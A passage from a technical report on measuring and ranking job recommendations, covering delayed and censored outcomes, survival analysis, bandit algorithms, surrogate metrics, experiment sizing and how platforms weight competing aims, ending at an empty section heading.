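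chance of a purchase within an hour = chance within 30 days × share of purchases that arrive within an hour

One model learns the chance of a purchase within 30 days from clicks that are an hour old, while the other learns the share from purchases as they arrive, however late.

A system that learns from outcomes as they arrive can misjudge how long they usually take, a problem that would also affect job sites. Suppose half of all hires take one month and half take two, and a site gets 1,000 applications in January but only 500 in February. Two thirds of the hires in March will then come from January's applications, so the typical wait will seem longer than it is. TWICE corrects for this by accounting for how many purchases it expected from each earlier period.

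Kwai, a video app, tested TWICE on 10 percent of its advertising traffic for eight days, then waited 30 days for the remaining purchases. Conversions were 2.1 percent higher than with the existing system, which already corrected for delays.

A job platform also needs to know whether the hire lasts, and online shopping has a close parallel in purchases that end in a refund. A late purchase turns an apparent failure into a success, while a late refund turns an apparent success into a failure. Using data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao, Luo and colleagues compared predicting kept purchases directly with predicting the two steps separately:

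P(kept purchase) = P(purchase) × (1 − P(refund, given a purchase))

The two approaches ranked items almost equally well, but the direct one overestimated kept purchases by 24 percent, compared with 4 percent for the two-step one. This supports using separate models for hiring and job retention. But the researchers had to follow shoppers for only six days, whereas a worker can leave a job at any time.

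### Workers who haven't left yet

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death or a resignation. For tenure, its basic quantity is the leaving rate:

leaving rate in month *t* = workers who leave in month *t* / workers still there at the start of month *t*

When the data end before a worker leaves, the worker's tenure is *censored*. If the worker started seven months before the data end, their tenure is known only to be at least seven months. The calculation counts them as still in the job for those seven months and excludes them after that.

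Leaving such workers out badly distorts the results. The table shows two invented employers that lose workers at the same constant rate, with an average stay of 20 months.

| | New employer | Old employer |
|---|---|---|
| Workers hired | 100, six months ago | 100, three years ago |
| Have left | 26 | 83 |
| Average stay of those who left | 2.9 months | 12.9 months |
| Months worked by all 100 | 518 | 1,669 |
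| Leaving rate (left / months worked) | 5% a month | 5% a month |

Anyone who has already left the new employer must have left within six months. A recommender that learned only from completed stays would therefore rank the new employer far below the old one, although their jobs last equally long. Counting the months worked by everyone, including people still in their jobs, gives the right estimate for both employers.

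The same gap appears in real data. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, service workers who had left had a median stay of 99 days. But about 46 percent of people hired without the test stayed at least six months, so the median for everyone in that group was probably closer to six months than to three. The LinkedIn study has a similar problem with job postings. A posting's duration is known only if the employer removed it before the data ended, so recent postings are counted only if they came down quickly.

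Leaving rates also let a platform estimate one-year retention without following each new group of hires for a year. Demographers calculate life expectancy from this year's deaths at every age, and a platform can do the same with last month's departures at every length of tenure. If 10 percent of workers leave in each of their first three months and 3 percent in each of the next nine, the share who last a year is

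0.9³ × 0.97⁹ = 0.55

The estimate mixes people hired at different times, so it will be wrong if recent hires behave differently later on.

Survival analysis usually assumes that censored workers are as likely to leave as others with the same tenure. This is plausible when the data end on a certain date, but less so when a platform infers departures from workers' profiles. Someone who moves to a better job may update their profile the same day, while someone who was laid off may leave the old job on it for months. The platform would then overestimate how long people stay at employers that lay off many workers.

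The reason for an exit matters too. *Variational Bayes survival analysis for unemployment modelling* (2021) used a public employment service's records to predict who would still be registered after 180 days. People left the register for jobs, but also for maternity leave or because they stopped meeting the service's requirements. A system that counted every exit as a success would reward the service even when people left for reasons other than finding work. For tenure, a platform could estimate separate rates for moves to another job and departures into unemployment, so that it doesn't penalize employers whose workers leave for better jobs.

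In the same study, 30 percent of the people wrongly predicted to leave within 180 days found work within another 60 days or left for maternity or some less common reason. A yes-or-no label with a fixed cutoff at day 180 doesn't distinguish them from people who stayed registered for years.

### Acting on partial outcomes

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and learns from the results. Most of these algorithms work best when results come quickly. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (*Impatient Bandits*, 2025) designed one for Spotify that doesn't have to wait for the full result. It tries to find new podcasts that people will listen to on many of the 60 days after they discover them.

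The algorithm first uses complete 60-day records from past podcasts to learn how many days people typically listen, how much this varies between podcasts, and how well listening on early days predicts listening on later ones. This gives it a starting estimate for a new podcast and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

It then updates the estimate every day as people listen or fail to come back. Suppose past podcasts averaged 10 days of listening with a standard deviation of 4, and first-week listening has a correlation of 0.8 with the 60-day total. If many people have tried a new podcast and its first week is one standard deviation above average, then

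new estimate = 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 days

remaining uncertainty = 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4 days

The algorithm has removed 40 percent of its uncertainty more than seven weeks before the first complete result. Zhang and colleagues also prove that early information lowers their upper limit on the average loss from not always recommending the best podcast, by the same factor as it reduces the uncertainty.

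The last step is to choose what to recommend, using a rule called Thompson sampling. For each podcast, the algorithm draws a random number from the range it considers plausible, then recommends the podcast with the highest draw. If an established podcast has an estimate of 14 days with an uncertainty of only 0.5, the algorithm will still recommend the new one about 37 percent of the time. This lets it test podcasts it is uncertain about and recommend them less often if the results are poor.

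In simulations with Spotify data, the algorithm did almost as well as one that saw all 60 days immediately. An algorithm that judged podcasts only by whether people came back the next day kept making serious mistakes. The researchers also tried replacing the oldest of 60 podcasts every day, which is closer to how a job board works. Waiting for complete results then never helped, because each podcast was removed at about the time its first complete results came in. Using partial results cut the losses by more than half.

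Almost all of this gain depended on the records of past podcasts. When the researchers replaced the learned starting point with an uninformative one, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited 60 days.

Spotify then ran a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. Both groups saw podcasts ranked by

score = P(listener tries it, if shown) × expected days of listening, if tried

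which has the same form as the chance of a hire times the expected length of the job. The old system learned the second factor only from people who had discovered a podcast at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer podcasts a standard value. The new system used partial results.

For recently released podcasts, the share of recommendations that led someone to try the podcast rose by nearly 30 percent, and 60-day listening per recommendation rose by more than 50 percent. Across all podcasts, days of listening per recommendation rose by 7 percent, but slightly fewer recommendations led someone to try a podcast, so a team that counted only first listens would have rejected the change.

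The test left out Thompson sampling. Both systems always ranked podcasts by their best estimates, so the gains came entirely from using partial results. The evidence for deliberate experimentation comes from simulations. All of this evidence concerns audio, where a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of a listener's time.

### What is different about jobs

A recommender cannot learn whether people stay in a job that only one person will ever take, however it updates its estimates. A typical podcast in Spotify's data had about 5,800 listeners whose behavior the researchers could follow, while Bied and colleagues' data had one recorded hire for every seven vacancies.

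A recommender therefore has to learn about groups of similar vacancies, such as those from one employer or in one occupation. Even these groups may have too few hires for a reliable estimate. If 70 percent of an employer's hires stay at least 90 days, an estimate of that rate from 10 hires can be off by 28 percentage points, compared with 9 points from 100 hires. The estimate becomes more reliable if the employer's record is combined with the average for similar employers, as in the earlier formula for estimating the quality of a match.

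Suppose the group's average retention rate is 70 percent and employers' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. An employer's own rate gets a weight of *n* / (*n* + 21), where *n* is its number of hires, and the group average gets the rest. An employer that kept 5 of its 10 hires gets an estimate of 64 percent, while one that kept 50 of 100 gets 53 percent. The first estimate stays closer to the group average because a low rate over only 10 hires could more easily be bad luck.

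Vacancies also close so quickly that even a hire usually comes too late to change how the platform ranks them. The platform can still use what it learns to rank the employer's next vacancy or similar ones elsewhere, so the first step of Impatient Bandits, learning from past items, suits jobs better than its daily updates.

The platform could still update the recommender daily using early signals. If an employer usually replies within three days and has ignored its last 40 applicants, the platform can lower that vacancy's estimated chance of a hire while the posting is still up.

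The job market may change before the outcomes arrive. In the Swiss refugee trial, Bansak and colleagues used an algorithm initially trained on pre-pandemic records. It had no detectable effect on refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but it raised the share of months in work by 3.9 percentage points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. This is probably because the old records reflected the job market poorly during the pandemic and better afterwards. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and other differences between the years may have contributed.

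Waiting longer for labels makes the training data more outdated. A model trained on one-year retention learns from people hired at least a year ago, perhaps before a wave of layoffs or a rise in the minimum wage. A platform can reduce this problem by using old data only for things that change slowly, such as which occupations have high turnover, and recent data for things that change fast, such as which employers are hiring.

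Experimentation is also harder to justify with jobs than with podcasts, because someone has to be among the first to work for an unfamiliar employer, and a bad job does far more harm than a bad podcast. But a platform that never shows such an employer's vacancies will never find out whether people stay there. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines a similar problem for firms, which learn how good applicants are only by interviewing them. The study's algorithms therefore learn from people who got interviews, and later from those the algorithms select. A reasonable compromise for a platform is to experiment only among vacancies with nearly equal scores, and to stop early if the first applicants hear nothing or the first hires leave.

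### What can train a ranker now

| Outcome | Earliest it is known | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's reply or an interview | Days to weeks | Train the ranker, correcting for delay |
| Hire | About a month | Train the ranker, correcting for delay and missing reports |
| Still in the job after 90 days | About four months | Adjust scores by employer or occupation |
| Still in the job after a year | About thirteen months | Adjust scores by occupation, and check the ranker |
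| Earnings over three years | More than three years | Check the ranker |

A ranker can learn from replies and hires now, and LinkedIn's Top Applicant Jobs already learns from replies. Hires are scarcer, so they work best when combined with applications and stated preferences, as in the French system Vadore.2.

A recommender can use job retention to improve its ranking if someone records departures, as employers do for the hiring platform in Mexico. A public employment service with access to payroll records could do the same for a whole country. A job board that learns about departures only from profiles should check a sample of the profiles against payroll records or a survey before using them in its ranking.

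Earnings over several years arrive too late for training, but a job board can use them to check whether a ranking worked. The check only compares the averages of two groups, so it doesn't matter that each vacancy has few hires or closed long ago. The Swiss trial detected an effect over three years with 2,000 cases. A job board would need many more cases, because a ranking changes the jobs of only a few users, while the Swiss algorithm's recommendations determined where most refugees went.

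The platform can run such a check only if it prepares before the earnings data arrive. It has to assign users to rankings at random, record what each of them saw, and get permission to link those records to later earnings.

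## When can an early measure stand in for a late one?

A job board that checks its rankings against three years of earnings still has to decide this month whether to launch a new ranking. Partial outcomes can help it train the new ranking, but it also needs to know whether that ranking will leave more people in lasting jobs than the old one. It needs a surrogate, an early outcome it can use to estimate the new ranking's effect on a later one.

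### Predicting the late outcome

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one estimate. Their method uses an experiment with early outcomes only, plus older records with both early and late outcomes. The older records show how to predict the late outcome from the early ones. The platform makes this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups:

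estimated late effect = average prediction with the new ranking − average prediction with the old ranking

Suppose that in the older records, each interview is associated with 0.1 more lasting jobs and each application with 0.002 more. If a new ranking adds 50 interviews and 1,000 applications, its estimated effect is 7 more lasting jobs.

Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the ranking affects the late outcome only through the early ones. Among people with the same early outcomes and background, those who saw the new ranking must later do as well, on average, as those who saw the old one. The second, comparability, is that early outcomes predict late ones in the experiment just as they did in the older records.

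Chen (2026) points out in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* that an early measure can fail as a surrogate even if the ranking affects the late outcome only through that measure. Suppose only very determined people get hired under the old ranking, and determined people also tend to stay. A new ranking that makes it easier to get hired will bring in less determined people, who tend to leave sooner. A hire then predicts a lasting job less well than before, although the ranking hasn't changed what any job is like.

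Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, California's welfare-to-work program. In Riverside County, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the program and 1,040 to a control group. The researchers set aside Riverside's later outcomes and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare receipt, using the relationship they had learned from 13,725 people in three other counties. The program had actually raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years.

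| Early data used | Early effect on employment | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index was nearly right. Assuming the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure, because much of the early gain faded.

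But six quarters is a year and a half, far longer than a typical platform test. With one quarter of data, the index captured only about a sixth of the true effect. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results to compare with. A platform without such results couldn't tell how many quarters it needed.

The data also failed the test for comparability. Among people with the same background and first six quarters, later employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than in the other counties. A shortfall that is the same for everyone cancels out in a comparison of two groups, which may be why the estimate was still good. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The estimate therefore depends heavily on that assumption. Athey and colleagues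 recommend building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies.

### More hires, fewer lasting jobs

A job platform can easily break the surrogacy assumption. Suppose that 80 percent of people hired into permanent jobs are still there after a year, but only 20 percent of those hired on short contracts are. Under the old ranking, 60 percent of all hires last a year, so the platform predicts 0.6 lasting jobs per hire. If an engineer then builds a ranking that produces more hires by favoring short contracts, fewer than 60 percent of hires will last a year, and the platform's prediction will be too high.

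| Per million recommendations | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hires into permanent jobs | 280 | 240 |
| Hires on short contracts | 140 | 260 |
| All hires | 420 | 500 |
| Lasting jobs predicted from hires | 252 | 300 |
| Actual lasting jobs | 252 | 244 |

The platform expects 48 more lasting jobs and gets 8 fewer. Including the type of contract in the prediction would fix this particular mistake, since the platform would then predict 244 lasting jobs (80 percent of 240 plus 20 percent of 260). Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for the same reason. A misleading advertisement can raise clicks without raising sales, but it is less likely to also raise the time people spend on the seller's site.

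Adding early measures improves the prediction only for differences that were recorded. If the next ranking favors permanent jobs with unpopular night shifts, a retention prediction based on hires and contract types will again be too high.

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when the effect on the late measure runs in the opposite direction from what the early measure predicts. Comparing individuals won't reveal it. In the example, people who get hired are far more likely to have a lasting job than people who don't, since nobody can keep a job without getting it first. But the ranking that produces more hires leads to fewer lasting jobs.

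### Thumbtack's five checks

In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the paradox with synthetic data. They work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, where a bandit algorithm chooses which notification to send each user. In their data, the proxy was the true outcome plus a bonus, and the worst notification got the largest bonus.

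The proxy correlated strongly with the true outcome across users (+0.77), but the correlation across messages was −1.0, so the proxy ranked the messages in exactly the wrong order. Sending everyone the message with the highest average proxy produced half the true outcome of choosing messages at random, and a third of what the best message would have produced.

Lee and colleagues propose five checks to run on past data before trusting a proxy.

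| Check | Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment | Does a higher proxy mean a better late outcome? | Compare averages across options as well as across users |
| 2. Need for personalization | Is it worth choosing a different option for each user? | Compare with sending everyone the best single option |
| 3. Learnability | Can the algorithm learn from this proxy fast enough? | Replay past records in order and watch it learn |
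| 4. Sound estimates | Could noise explain the apparent gain? | Use valid confidence intervals and check how many past records are relevant |
| 5. Delay | When will the results be reliable? | Add up the waits for the proxy, for enough users and for the late outcome |

On a job site, the options in the first check could be past rankings or types of vacancy. A site that had tested several rankings could see whether those that led to more hires also led to more jobs that lasted.

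The third check matters because a well-aligned proxy may be too rare to learn from. In one simulation, two proxies pointed to the same best option, but the algorithm saw one every time and the other a tenth of the time. It learned the right choice from either proxy when it got all the data at once. When it learned step by step, it did 50 percentage points better early on with the frequent proxy. This supports learning from applications instead of hires, but only if applications pass the first check.

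The fourth check is whether enough past records are relevant to the new policy. If a company chose at random among five messages for each user, only about a fifth of its records show what happened when a user got the message the new policy would choose. Even a large log may therefore be too small to detect a modest gain.

A proxy can pass the alignment check and still do harm. In another test, using public data on forest types, Lee and colleagues gradually distorted a proxy by giving rare types more weight. At one setting, choosing by the proxy was 27 percent less accurate than always choosing the most common type, even though the correlation across options was still +0.21. The correlation became clearly negative only with more distortion. The researchers therefore treat a pass as permission to run a live test, not as proof that the proxy works.

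The researchers also found a possible real case at Thumbtack, where a same-day proxy had a correlation of about −0.8 with later conversions across five messages. With so few messages, this could be chance. In a later test, a one-day proxy would again have favored messages whose results after 25 days were middling at best. The new system didn't improve overall business results, which the researchers attribute to the messages being too similar. They haven't yet run an experiment comparing the proxy they selected using their checks with the one they rejected.

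### How often early results reverse

Experience at other platforms suggests that short and long tests usually point in the same direction. Participants in the industry workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues mostly agreed. In 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same launch decision 95 percent of the time. The participants also said that an early version of the late measure, such as visits this week in place of visits over six months, is often hard to improve on.

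Some of the exceptions closely resemble job recommendations. Reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of what people saw. For example, Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including ones against clickbait, to rank what a random group of users saw. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Early versions of the late measure also worked poorly for rare, one-time events, such as booking a trip. Getting a job is also such an event, and one-year retention can't be measured after two weeks.

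The participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than ordinary user records. Keen job seekers both apply more and get hired more, so user records can make applications look more useful than they are. Past experiments show whether changes that raised applications also raised hires. Airbnb had enough experiments to learn surrogates this way. *Variance Reduction Using In-Experiment Data* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared an early indicator with a delayed outcome across 141 experiments and found a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.64 for the best earlier indicator.

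Even experiments can mislead if they are small. If one group happens to contain more keen job seekers, it will have both more applications and more hires, regardless of the ranking. Over many tests, these chance differences create a correlation between the measured effects on applications and hires. A platform can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment in half, then measuring the effect on applications in one half and the effect on hires in the other.

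Another problem is that most job sites have run few tests long enough to measure retention. Sigerson and colleagues note that a platform needs at least as many long tests as there are early measures in the index. Running fewer is still worthwhile, since a single long test can show that an index is badly wrong.

### Allowing for prediction errors

LinkedIn's predicted confirmed hire, a model's estimate of hires, is an early surrogate used in the job market. *Online Experimentation with Surrogate Metrics*, which described the metric in 2021, warns that an ordinary test on predicted outcomes tends to produce many false positives, and that the ranking it favors may not be the better one. The paper therefore adjusts the comparison for prediction errors.

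Statsig's *Introducing surrogate metrics* describes this kind of correction in software that companies use to run experiments. The customer enters the model's mean squared error, and the software widens the confidence interval to allow for it. In a simple version, with *n* users in each group,

variance of the estimated effect = 2 × (variance of the predictions + mean squared error) / *n*

Suppose 4 users in 1,000 get hired, and the predicted chances are accurate on average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The variance of the predictions is 0.0001, while the variance of actual hires is about 0.004. The correction makes the interval about six times wider, as wide as it would be with actual hires, so the platform gets its answer sooner but needs just as many users.

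The correction accounts for random errors but not for errors that favor one ranking. In the short-contract example, predictions for the new ranking are too high on average, so a larger test would narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

### Correcting a proxy with the outcomes that have arrived

Prediction-powered inference uses the late outcomes that have already arrived to correct the predictions for everyone else. If a site enrolls users evenly over a year and needs 13 months to confirm a lasting job, then after 16 months it knows the outcomes of the first quarter of users. It has early measures for all of them. Chen studies a version that estimates

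effect = actual effect among early users + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among early users)

The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on actual outcomes alone.

Suppose predictions for all users show the new ranking adding 2.4 lasting jobs per 1,000. Among early users, the predicted gain is 2.0 but the actual gain is 1.0. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 1.0 + 2.4 − 2.0 = 1.4. A surrogate index would give 2.4.

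Chen compared the methods in simulations with 10,000 users, a fifth of whom had known outcomes. When surrogacy held, the surrogate index cut the typical error by about two thirds compared with using known outcomes alone, while prediction-powered inference cut it by less than 30 percent. But the index's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 68 percent of the time when a fifth of the effect bypassed the surrogate, and only 2 percent of the time when two fifths did. Prediction-powered intervals contained the true effect close to 95 percent of the time in both cases.

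Chen tested using the more precise index by default and switching only when a warning shows that the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. When a fifth of the effect bypassed the surrogate, the warning appeared in only about 14 percent of simulations. When between 9 and 37 percent of the effect bypassed it, the index's intervals were unreliable, but the warning appeared no more than half the time. With 100,000 users, that range was 3 to 16 percent. More data makes a bypass easier to detect, but it also narrows the intervals, so a smaller bypass can make them unreliable.

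The same problem appears in real data from Hillstrom, an email marketing experiment that randomly assigned 64,000 customers to receive a campaign or no email. The campaign raised the share of customers who visited the website from 10.6 to 16.7 percent and the share who bought something from 0.57 to 1.07 percent. The share of visitors who bought something also rose, from 5.4 to 6.4 percent, so visits alone don't capture the campaign's whole effect.

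About 6.2 percent of all visitors bought something. Multiplying that by the 6.1-point rise in visits gives an estimated gain of about 0.37 points in purchases, compared with an actual gain of 0.50. Chen hid 80 percent of the purchase outcomes at random, 500 times, and tried to recover the full result.

| Method | Average error, relative to the effect | 95% intervals containing the full result |
|---|---|---|
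| Known outcomes only | 1.4% | 97.2% |
| Surrogate index | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6% | 97.2% |

The warning appeared in only 11.4 percent of these attempts, so a team that relied on it would usually have accepted the wrong estimate.

Prediction-powered inference was accurate, but it was only about 3 percent more precise than using the known outcomes alone. Predicting a rare event from a website visit leaves most of the uncertainty in place, and predicting a lasting job from a click probably would too. The method can also fail when outcomes are very rare. In samples of 30,000 users from an advertising experiment where about 3 in 1,000 bought something, only 85 percent of its 95 percent intervals contained the result from the full experiment.

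It also assumes that the users with known outcomes are a random sample, but on a job site they would be the ones who joined the test first. If the test starts in January, those job seekers may differ from the ones who arrive in September. In a simulation where the effect grew during enrollment, the estimate was about a third too low.

### Comparing only the people who got hired

A simpler mistake is to compare job retention only among the people hired under each ranking. The ranking affects who gets hired, so the two groups of hires are no longer alike, even though the platform assigned users to rankings at random.

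Suppose the old ranking produces 420 hires, of whom 252 stay a year, for a retention rate of 60 percent. A cautious ranking, which shows people only vacancies where they are very likely to stay, produces 300 hires, of whom 210 stay a year. Retention rises to 70 percent, but 42 fewer people stay a year.

The mistake can also make a good ranking look bad. Suppose another ranking produces the same 420 hires plus 100 more, all people who would otherwise have found no job, and 45 of those 100 stay. Retention falls from 60 to 57 percent, even though 45 more people have lasting jobs and nobody is worse off.

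Chen explains that better predictions can't solve this because someone who was never hired has no job to stay in, so there is no retention for the platform to estimate. Adjusting for age or experience doesn't solve it either, unless those characteristics explain every relevant difference between the people hired under each ranking.

The remedy is to use an outcome that exists for everyone in the test, such as "hired and still employed at 12 months". Anyone who is never hired, or who is hired but leaves work within the year, counts as 0. On this measure the cautious ranking produces 210 successes against 252, and the ranking with 100 extra hires produces 297.

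### How large the test has to be

The drawback of this measure is that successes are very rare. Suppose a ranking produces 0.42 hires per 1,000 recommendations, and a new one leaves that rate unchanged but raises one-year retention from 60 to 65 percent. The chances that a recommendation leads to a lasting job are

old ranking: *p*₁ = 0.00042 × 0.60 = 0.000252

new ranking: *p*₂ = 0.00042 × 0.65 = 0.000273

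Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the size of a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a yes-or-no outcome and the usual 5 percent significance level, it becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* = 7.84 × 0.000525 / 0.000021² ≈ 9.3 million

Each group therefore needs about 9.3 million recommendations, which would lead to about 3,900 hires. That is 49 times as many as the entire 2022 French field test. This calculation treats recommendations as independent, so a real test would need more.

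At the rate in the French study's results table, 0.42 hires per 10,000, each group would need about 93 million.

Comparing retention only among people who were hired appears to require about 1,470 hires per group, or 3.5 million recommendations. This sample is smaller because the comparison ignores differences in who gets hired.

Most job sites can't run a test with 9.3 million recommendations per group. They will have a precise estimate of the effect on some proxy and a very noisy estimate of the effect on lasting jobs. Chou, who works at Netflix, proposes combining the two:

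combined effect = *a* × effect on the proxy + (1 − *a*) × effect on the late outcome

The best value of *a* depends on how closely the two effects matched in past experiments and on the size of the new experiment. Under the settings in Chou's simulations, the late outcome should get about 7 percent of the weight when each group has 1,000 people and 89 percent when it has 20,000. A company should run many small tests if its proxy is good and fewer, larger ones if it is poor. A job site would still need some past tests with retention data to tell whether its proxy is good.

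### When the two groups compete

All these methods assume that the ranking one person sees doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Job seekers compete for the same vacancies, so this is often false, and a larger sample doesn't help.

One danger is displacement, as in the French job placement program. If users with the new ranking take jobs that other users would otherwise have got, the test measures an advantage that disappears when everyone has the new ranking.

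Competition can also hide a benefit. If a new ranking steers people away from crowded vacancies, users with the old ranking face less competition there and do better too. The difference between the groups is then smaller than the gain from launching the ranking for everyone. (On Wantedly, the groups overlapped for another reason, since many candidates appeared in front of both kinds of recruiter.)

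Randomizing by local market deals with both problems. The site randomly assigns each commuting area the new or the old ranking, then compares total lasting jobs per user. People then compete mainly with others who see the same ranking. Some will still compete with people who see the other ranking if they commute between areas or apply for remote jobs, so the areas should be large, and remote vacancies may need a separate test.

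This makes the test much more expensive, because people in the same area share the same economy. The number of recommendations needed rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of recommendations per area and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between areas. If each area supplies 50,000 recommendations and ρ is only 0.0001, the factor is 6, and 9.3 million becomes 56 million per group. Pairing areas with similar past hiring rates before assigning the rankings would reduce this.

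Splitting budgets solves a different problem, which arises when employers pay for each click. Suppose both groups draw on the same employer's $100 budget. If the new ranking gets clicks faster, it may use $70 and leave $30 for the old one. The new ranking then appears to bring in more than twice as much revenue, although the employer would have spent $100 either way. To prevent this, the site can give each group half of the users and half of every employer's budget.

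A split budget doesn't stop people in the two groups from competing for the same job. An employer with 40 warehouse openings could reserve 20 for each group, but a vacancy with one opening can't be divided. For those vacancies, the site would still have to randomize by local market.

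## Who decides what counts, and how can they check the system?

An experiment can show that a new ranking produces more hires but fewer lasting jobs. Someone still has to decide whether that is an improvement. On most platforms, engineers and managers have already made that decision by choosing the weights in the scoring formula.

### The weights in a matching score

The French public employment service ranks vacancies by how well they fit what a job seeker asked for and can do. Bied and colleagues rebuilt a simpler version of its formula with the service's own weights:

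score = sum over all criteria of (weight × fit)

Fit runs from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Occupation and skills each have a weight of 0.332, and location has a weight of 0.1. The reservation wage, the lowest pay the job seeker would accept, has a weight of 0.066. Diplomas, working hours, driving license, languages and years of experience have 0.033 each. Contract type and duration together have 0.003.

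These numbers have odd consequences. A vacancy that completely fails the pay criterion loses 0.066, the same as one whose skills fit is 20 percentage points lower. People give a reservation wage as a minimum, but in a weighted sum a good fit elsewhere can make up for missing it. Contract type hardly matters at all. Someone who wants a permanent job could see a one-week contract ranked first because its occupation fits one percentage point better. (The service's real formula has smoother rules and some cutoffs, for example on location, which the simpler version leaves out.)

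A system with a single target also uses weights. If it ranks vacancies by the predicted chance of a hire, it gives hires a weight of 1 and pay, hours and duration a weight of 0, so those three matter only when they affect who applies or gets hired.

### Estimating weights from applications

A platform can also estimate the weights from what people apply for. Bied and colleagues looked at which vacancies job seekers in transport and logistics applied for, out of those they had clicked on during one week of 2019. A criterion gets a large weight if a better fit makes an application much more likely, holding constant the other criteria and the estimated chance of success. The table sets the weight of occupation to 1 in both columns.

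| Criterion | Service's weight | Weight estimated from applications |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skills | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Location | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Reservation wage | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Diploma | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Contract duration | 0.01, including type | 0.24 |
| Contract type | included above | 0.03 |
| Years of experience | 0.10 | −1.75 |

By this estimate, location matters to these job seekers about as much as occupation, and pay matters twice as much as the service assumes. Contract duration matters far more than its official weight suggests, and the estimate for duration is probably still too low, because people will apply for a short job if it is better than continuing to search.

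The method assumes that people know what a job is like when they apply, that they can judge their chances, and that everyone in the group has the same priorities. It also learns only from people who applied for some, but not all, of the vacancies they opened. Of the 8,105 job seekers in the data, 869 applied for at least one vacancy.

Taken literally, the negative weight on experience means the service should recommend jobs that ask for the wrong amount of experience. Bied and colleagues call this result unexpected, and no sensible service would act on it. So estimating weights still requires judgment, because somebody has to notice a result like this and decide what to do about it.

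### Weighted sums, floors and frontiers

A weighted sum is only one way to combine several aims. The table applies it to the three invented vacancies. A fills fast but loses people, B is the best job, and C keeps people who have nowhere else to go. Hires, workers still in the job after a year and first-year surplus are measured in different units, so the table shows each as a share of the best result among the three vacancies.

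| | Vacancy A | Vacancy B | Vacancy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Still in the job after a year | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| First-year surplus | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Weighted sum: a third on each | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Weighted sum: half on hires, a quarter on each of the others | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

B ranks first when the three aims have equal weight, but A overtakes it once hires get more than about 38 percent of the weight and the other two aims share the rest equally.

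Another method maximizes one aim and sets minimums for the others. Suppose the platform wants as many hires as possible, provided that 1,000 recommendations leave at least 6 people in the job after a year and produce a surplus of at least 10,000. A fails the first condition because only 5 people stay, and C fails the second. That leaves B, however much the platform cares about hires. The minimums prevent A's many hires from making up for its other results, as they did in the weighted sum with half the weight on hires.

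Floors can be fragile, though. If 6 of A's 20 hires stayed instead of 5, A would meet both conditions and rank first.

A less obvious problem with weighted sums is that scaling can let a new vacancy change the ranking of existing ones. Suppose a fourth vacancy appears with 5 hires, all of whom stay the year, and a surplus of 60,000. The surpluses of A and B are now much smaller shares of the best result. With equal weights, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.56, so A overtakes B although neither job has changed.

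A fixed exchange rate avoids this. A produces 11 more hires than B but 14,300 less surplus, so a platform that prefers A must value each extra hire at 1,300 or more on top of its surplus. A manager can defend or reject that figure more easily than a weight of 0.5.

A frontier shows a decision-maker the options where improving on one aim means doing worse on another. Showing only A gives 20 hires and a surplus of 13,000, showing only B gives 9 and 27,300, and splitting recommendations equally gives 14.5 and 20,150. Maximizing a weighted sum of hires and surplus would mean showing the same vacancy every time, except in an exact tie. Maximizing hires with a surplus floor of 20,000 would give B about 49 percent of the recommendations and produce 14.6 hires. The frontier includes all these choices and shows how much of one aim each gives up for the other, but it becomes hard to read with more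 than two or three aims.

The choice of what to measure can matter more than the method. If a platform recorded only hires and job retention, no sensible method would choose B over C.

Rus and colleagues show how difficult it is to avoid choosing weights. They rank vacancies by

score = α × job seeker's predicted interest + (1 − α) × recruiter's predicted interest

In one version, the system tries 101 values of α for each user and keeps the one with the best combined result on several fairness measures. But those measures also need weights, which the researchers all set to 1. FA\*IR, one of the methods they compare theirs with, instead keeps a disadvantaged group's share of the list above a minimum.

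### Revenue against relevance at LinkedIn

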